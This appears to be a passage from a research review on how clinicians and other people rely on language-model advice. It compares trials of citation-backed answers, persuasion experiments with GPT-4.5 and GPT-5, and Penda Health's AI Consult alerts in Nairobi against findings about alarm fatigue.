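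Doctors seeing real patients may be harder to influence. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomized trial in which some specialists received a chatbot's assessments. An analysis could barely distinguish these specialists' clinical notes from those of doctors without the assessments, so there was no sign that the specialists simply adopted the chatbot's text. But the analysis compared all the notes together, so if the chatbot was seldom wrong, doctors could have followed most of its errors without changing the overall pattern.

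### When a wrong answer comes with citations

Citations should make an explanation easier to check, since a doctor can read the source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 exam-style questions alone and then saw answers from CORA, a system built on Llama-4 Scout that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. The physicians rated whether each cited source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

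Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Those who were wrong at first switched to the right answer 64% of the time when CORA was right. Physicians also gave up a right answer 35% of the time when CORA was wrong. Both rates depended heavily on the citations.

| Physician's view of the citations | Wrong first answer corrected when CORA was right | Right first answer abandoned when CORA was wrong |
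|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Physicians followed right advice about four times as often as wrong advice when the cited source did not appear to support it, but followed both most of the time when it did. The supportive citations were not assigned at random, so physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more inclined to read the source as supporting it.

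Physicians' reliance on citations was partly justified. CORA was right on 93% of questions where most raters found at least one supporting source and on 66% of the others. But physicians trusted CORA too little when they saw no support. In the 75 decisions in the bottom row of the table, either the physician or CORA was right. CORA was right in 50 of them, but physicians accepted only 17 of those answers.

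The counts published by Chanda and colleagues imply that CORA was right in about 87.5% of the 736 decisions, so physicians would have scored higher by copying every answer. GPT-4 alone also outperformed every group of radiologists in Spitzer's study. In both experiments, doctors lost more by rejecting right answers than by accepting wrong ones. Quiz questions favour the model because they contain all the information needed and have one agreed answer. But reducing overreliance is not enough if it also makes doctors reject more of the right advice.

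### Newer models make fewer errors

Most of these experiments used models that are now several generations old, such as GPT-4, GPT-4V and ChatGPT-4o. Newer models err less often. Chanda and colleagues ran CORA with five models on 2,207 dermatology exam questions. Accuracy was 85.5% with Gemma 3, the weakest, and 93.0% with GPT-5. On harder, open-ended questions from recent case reports, accuracy was 60.2% with Gemma 3 and 80.5% with GPT-5.

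A lower error rate means that clinicians see fewer wrong answers, but it doesn't make each wrong answer less persuasive or less harmful. A crossover trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) illustrates this with PulmoFoundation, an AI that reads tissue images and is not a chatbot. Its prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%). In 12 readings, a pathologist's accuracy suffered because they adopted a wrong prediction. Those 12 were 0.2% of all readings, but 10% of the readings where the AI was wrong.

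The total harm depends on both rates. In Chanda's experiment, CORA was wrong in 12.5% of decisions, and the physician had initially been right in about half of those. The first row below scales those results to 1,000 decisions. The other rows assume a better model that is wrong 7% of the time, as CORA was with GPT-5 on the exam questions.

| Model | Wrong answers per 1,000 decisions | Physician right at first | Share who abandon the right answer | Right answers lost |
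|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 Scout, as observed | 125 | 65 | 35% | 23 |
| Better model, equally persuasive when wrong | 70 | 37 | 35% | 13 |
| Better model, as persuasive as an answer with supportive citations | 70 | 37 | 65% | 24 |

The better model nearly halves the number of right answers physicians lose if they resist wrong answers as well as before. That reduction disappears if they resist its errors only as well as they resisted errors with apparently supportive citations, though they would still benefit from more right advice. Their resistance could weaken if a better model writes more convincing explanations, or if its remaining errors are the ones that even a careful reader would miss.

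## Which findings about alarms hold for language-model explanations?

Alarm research suggests that people respond more to a system that has usually been right, that false alarms make them respond less, that trust recovers more slowly than it falls, and that people need feedback to learn how reliable a system is. These findings may not hold for language-model explanations, because people encounter and check explanations differently from alarms. Most alarm research is about how reliance changes as people find out how often a system is wrong, but most trials of explanations measure only whether people follow an answer.

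### How an explanation differs from an alarm

A false alarm is usually obvious at the bedside, but a doctor who reads a wrong explanation may not notice the error. A model that writes well could therefore seem more accurate than it is. Suppose two models each give 10 wrong answers in 100, and a doctor notices six errors from one but only two from the other, which writes more convincingly. The models appear to the doctor to be 94% and 98% accurate, though both are right 90% of the time. With alarms, clinicians can easily underestimate accuracy instead, because a true alert can look false once treatment has worked.

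Alarms also interrupt people, whereas doctors usually have to ask a language model for an explanation. They are most likely to ask about cases they are unsure of, where a wrong answer is hardest to spot. A doctor who loses faith in the model can stop asking and won't notice if the model improves, just as a nurse who ignores every alert won't notice if the alerts become more accurate.

A language model's explanation also contains evidence that a doctor can assess. A low-oxygen alarm sounds the same whether the patient is in danger or the sensor has slipped, so until a nurse checks the patient, the nurse has little to go on besides the monitor's past accuracy. A doctor can weigh a model's argument as well as its past accuracy, so past errors may matter less than they do with a monitor.

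### Does reliance follow a model's record?

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much a language model's track record matters when people can also discuss its answers with it. In four experiments, participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor for up to five minutes each and answered those five again.

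The advisor was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth, and the researchers told it which answer to defend. In the first four conversations it defended the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the condition. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, and the table gives the share of participants who then adopted the model's answer.

| Experiment | Participants saw the correct answers? | Confidence in own answer beforehand | Model right four times | Model right twice | Model wrong four times |
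|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 95% | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | 95% | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | Not tested |

Experiment 3 is the best test of feedback because the researchers randomly chose which of the 420 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. Students who saw it followed the model with a perfect record far more often than the one that had made four errors in a row (67% against 21%). Students who didn't see it followed the model with the perfect record 38% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

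Relying on a model's record also has a weakness. In experiment 3, the model's last answer was always wrong, and the students had been 95% confident in the right answer. Yet 67% of them gave up the right answer after seeing only four good answers from the model. Feedback had brought their reliance into line with the model's record, but it didn't help them recognize the exception. Clinicians who use an accurate model could face the same problem, since they would mostly see it being right.

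In experiment 1, by contrast, 61% of students followed a model they had just seen fail four times. With only two possible answers, a model that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because students can pick the other answer. Four errors don't prove that the model will be wrong again, but they give students little reason to agree with it. The students were very unsure of their own answers, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, so the model had less influence than the 61% figure would imply on its own.

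People tend to rely on a machine when they trust it more than themselves, which probably explains much of the difference between 61% and 21%. Students in experiment 1 rated the consistently wrong model only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but they also had little confidence in their own answers. If clinicians behave the same way, they will be most likely to follow a model with a poor record in the cases where they most want help.

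### Do errors reduce later reliance?

False alarms reduce compliance, and a language model's errors had a similar effect when participants learned of them. In experiment 1, among students who initially disagreed with the model, the share who came to agree with it fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth when the model was consistently wrong. The share fell from 77% to 54% when the model was right half of the time, and rose from 80% to 95% when it was always right.

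Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained. In experiment 4, which recruited adults online, the model persuaded 83% of the participants who disagreed with it in the first conversation. After the model had given four right answers, the share was 90%, which was not a significant increase.

That conclusion may go too far. A starting level of 83% left little room for an increase, and the model was defending the right answer in most of those first conversations, which made it easier to believe. An exploratory comparison that removed this advantage found a rise from 74% to 90%. In experiment 3, students followed the consistently right model 67% of the time with feedback and 38% without it. With about 50 people in each group, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Successes can evidently raise reliance too, if people learn of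 them and don't already rely on the model heavily.

Experiment 4 also included human advisors, whose past accuracy had little effect on whether participants followed them. Participants followed 51% of those who had always been right and 45% of those who had been right half of the time. For the language model, the corresponding figures were 90% and 55%. In this respect, participants treated the model more like a device than a colleague, which is a reason to expect some findings about alarms to apply to language models.

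### What do the reasons add?

Some students in experiment 3 saw only a one-line hint with the model's answer, which is close to an alert without an explanation.

| Advice in experiment 3 | Followed after four right answers | Followed after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

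The conversations increased reliance on both good and bad models. By the researchers' main measure, the model's record mattered about as much for hints as for conversations. Reasons therefore seem mainly to increase reliance by a similar amount whatever the model's record, beyond what that record justifies.

Still, participants could sometimes tell a false argument from a true one. In the first conversations of experiments 1 and 2, before participants knew anything about the model's record, the model persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. Across all four experiments, this advantage for true answers was about 17 percentage points among people who were 90% confident and about 1 point among those 50% confident. Hints gave no such advantage. An explanation therefore contains useful evidence, but mostly for people who already have firm views on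 the subject.

Without feedback, recognizing individual errors didn't make people warier of the model. In experiment 2, students thought the consistently wrong model had made errors about as often as the one that was right half the time, and in the last conversation they followed both as readily as the one that was always right. A doctor who rejects one bad explanation may likewise be no more careful with the next. Nurses can make the opposite mistake with alarms, letting their doubts about false ones spread to true ones.

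None of this is direct evidence about clinicians. The first three experiments used students at one US university, participants got no reward for correct answers, and the researchers had instructed the model to mislead people. Medical knowledge could make doctors harder to fool, but the experiments provide little evidence about real experts because only 3% of the expertise ratings were "advanced". Participants who rated themselves as more expert in a topic were no better at resisting the model, whereas those who liked to think hard about problems were.

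### AI Consult, a language model that issues alerts

The closest evidence from clinicians comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship, see most patients. In February 2024, Penda gave the officers AI Consult, a button in the electronic record that sent their notes to a language model for comments.

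*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians asked the model for comments in 4% of visits at first and in 47% eight months later. In interviews, they said their confidence had grown with training and support from colleagues. They also complained that the model recommended drugs unavailable in Kenya and sometimes misidentified medicines, for instance mistaking a local cough syrup for an antibiotic. Some asked only about complex cases, so the model could not catch mistakes in cases they wrongly thought were simple.

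Clinicians who ask a language model for advice don't always follow it. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. The treating clinicians changed nothing in response to the model in 62% of these visits. They acted at least partly on 58% of its harmful recommendations (67 of 115) but only 22% of its beneficial ones.

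Agweyu and colleagues suggest that a few answers unsuited to Kenya made clinicians lose confidence in the model and ignore its good advice too. This would be a cry-wolf effect, but distrust should have made clinicians reject the harmful advice as well. A likelier reason they followed harmful advice more readily than good advice is that the harmful advice often agreed with what they had already planned. When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, they found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the notes. Clinicians could "follow" such advice by doing nothing, whereas beneficial advice required them to change the plan.

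### Coloured alerts with written reasons

Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 so that clinicians no longer had to ask for its advice. GPT-4o now checks the notes as the clinician completes each part, and returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. A green tick means it found no concern, and a yellow bell marks advice the clinician may open or ignore. A red alert is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge but can then disregard.

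*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 57 clinicians who had this version with 49 for whom the software recorded the alerts but kept them hidden. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a randomized trial that followed a few days later.

| Period | What clinicians had | Measure | Result |
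|---|---|---|---|
| February to September 2024 | Comments on request | Visits in which they asked | 4%, rising to 47% |
| End of January 2025 | Automatic alerts | Visits that ended with an unresolved red alert | 35–40%, with or without the tool |
| April 2025 | Faster automatic alerts, with coaching | Visits that ended with an unresolved red alert | 20% with the tool, 40% without |
| April to July 2025 | Automatic alerts, no added incentives | Red alerts followed | 19.5% fully, 57.3% partly, 23.2% not at all |

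Penda's staff reviewed the red alerts and found most of them sound, so false alerts don't seem to have caused the weak response at the start of 2025. The software was slow, so advice often arrived too late to use. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Penda then cut the average delay to under three seconds, revised the model's instructions and coached clinicians to write notes during the visit. It also showed each clinician how they ranked against colleagues in resolving red alerts.

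With the tool, fewer visits ended with an unresolved red alert. Roughly half of the improvement came from fewer visits starting with an alert, and half from clinicians resolving a larger share of alerts. The share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, perhaps because clinicians had learned what triggered one. If they had resolved the same proportion of alerts as before, about 30% of visits would still have ended with one, but only 20% did. This split is only an estimate, because an alert can also appear later in a visit that began without one.

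Some of the change was a real improvement in care. Independent physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, found 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with it than among those without it. In the first month, before the coaching, the difference was 4%. But the clinicians who left the most red alerts unresolved got worse again towards the end of the study. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

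The colours gave useful information about treatment errors, which the physicians found in 68% of visits that ended in red for treatment, 54% of those that ended in yellow and 34% of those that ended in green. Errors were still common after green, so a clinician who took green to mean that the treatment was right would be relying too much on the absence of an alert. Korom and colleagues had no comparison group with alerts of a single colour, so the study can't show whether grading made clinicians more selective, as it did for students in the simulated chemical plant.

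In the later trial, experts judged the model's advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 91.8% of 1,000 red alerts. Clinicians followed at least part of the advice in 77% of cases, whereas prescribers typically accept only about a fifth of drug-interaction alerts. This fits the idea that people respond more to a system that is usually right. But clinical officers have less training than most prescribers and may learn more from an alert. Advice can also be safe and appropriate without being needed.

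The experts nevertheless considered 716 of the 1,000 decisions unjustified. Clinicians ignored the advice completely in only 232 cases, so they followed some or all of it in at least 484 of the unjustified decisions. Treatment failed about equally often with the tool (2.2% of patients) and without it (2.0%), so the trial did not show that the alerts improved patients' health.

AI Consult also shows how unevenly clinicians get feedback. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer in Nairobi credited the tool with helping her catch a possible heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. She learned that the advice was right because a specialist confirmed the diagnosis, but she might never have found out if she had ignored it.

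### Has reliance on a language model recovered after errors?

Penda's clinicians began to act on alerts that they had mostly left unresolved, but this is weak evidence that trust recovered. There is little sign that they had distrusted the alerts before, and the software, the coaching and the rankings all changed within weeks. The coaching included real cases in which following a red alert had improved care. Such examples could raise trust in a bad tool as easily as in a good one, since they leave out the alerts that were wrong. Agweyu and colleagues give one figure for the whole trial, so it is unclear whether the response lasted once Penda stopped promoting the tool.

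The experiments by Jones and colleagues can't show whether trust recovers, because no model in them went from consistently wrong to consistently right. The best evidence on recovery is still the trivia experiment by Martell and colleagues, in which trust returned slowly after one error. Trust returned no faster when the system gave confidence scores than when it explained its abilities or gave users more control. The experiment measured trust only through ratings, not through how much users relied on the system.

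Penda could run a better test with its existing software. When it next installs a more accurate model, it could send half of its clinicians a monthly report showing which red alerts were correct, including those they ignored. If the response rate rose faster in that half, and mainly for correct alerts, the reports would have helped clinicians notice the improvement.

### The findings compared

| Finding about alarms | For language models | Study behind the mark |
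|---|---|---|
| People respond more to a system that has usually been right | Supported if they learn the outcomes | Jones and colleagues, students and online adults |
| Errors reduce later compliance | Supported if people learn of the errors; untested in clinicians | Jones and colleagues, students and online adults |
| People need feedback to learn how reliable a system is | Supported | Jones and colleagues, students |
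| People can get that feedback by checking the outputs themselves | Contradicted | Jones and colleagues, students |
| Trust recovers more slowly than it falls | Supported for ratings after one error | Martell and colleagues, 68 people |
| Clinicians respond more once a poor system improves | Untested | Korom and colleagues changed the software, coaching and incentives together |
| False alerts lead clinicians to ignore good ones | Untested | Agweyu and colleagues suggest it in their safety review, without a comparison |
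| Graded alerts make responses more selective | Untested | Korom and colleagues had no ungraded alerts for comparison |
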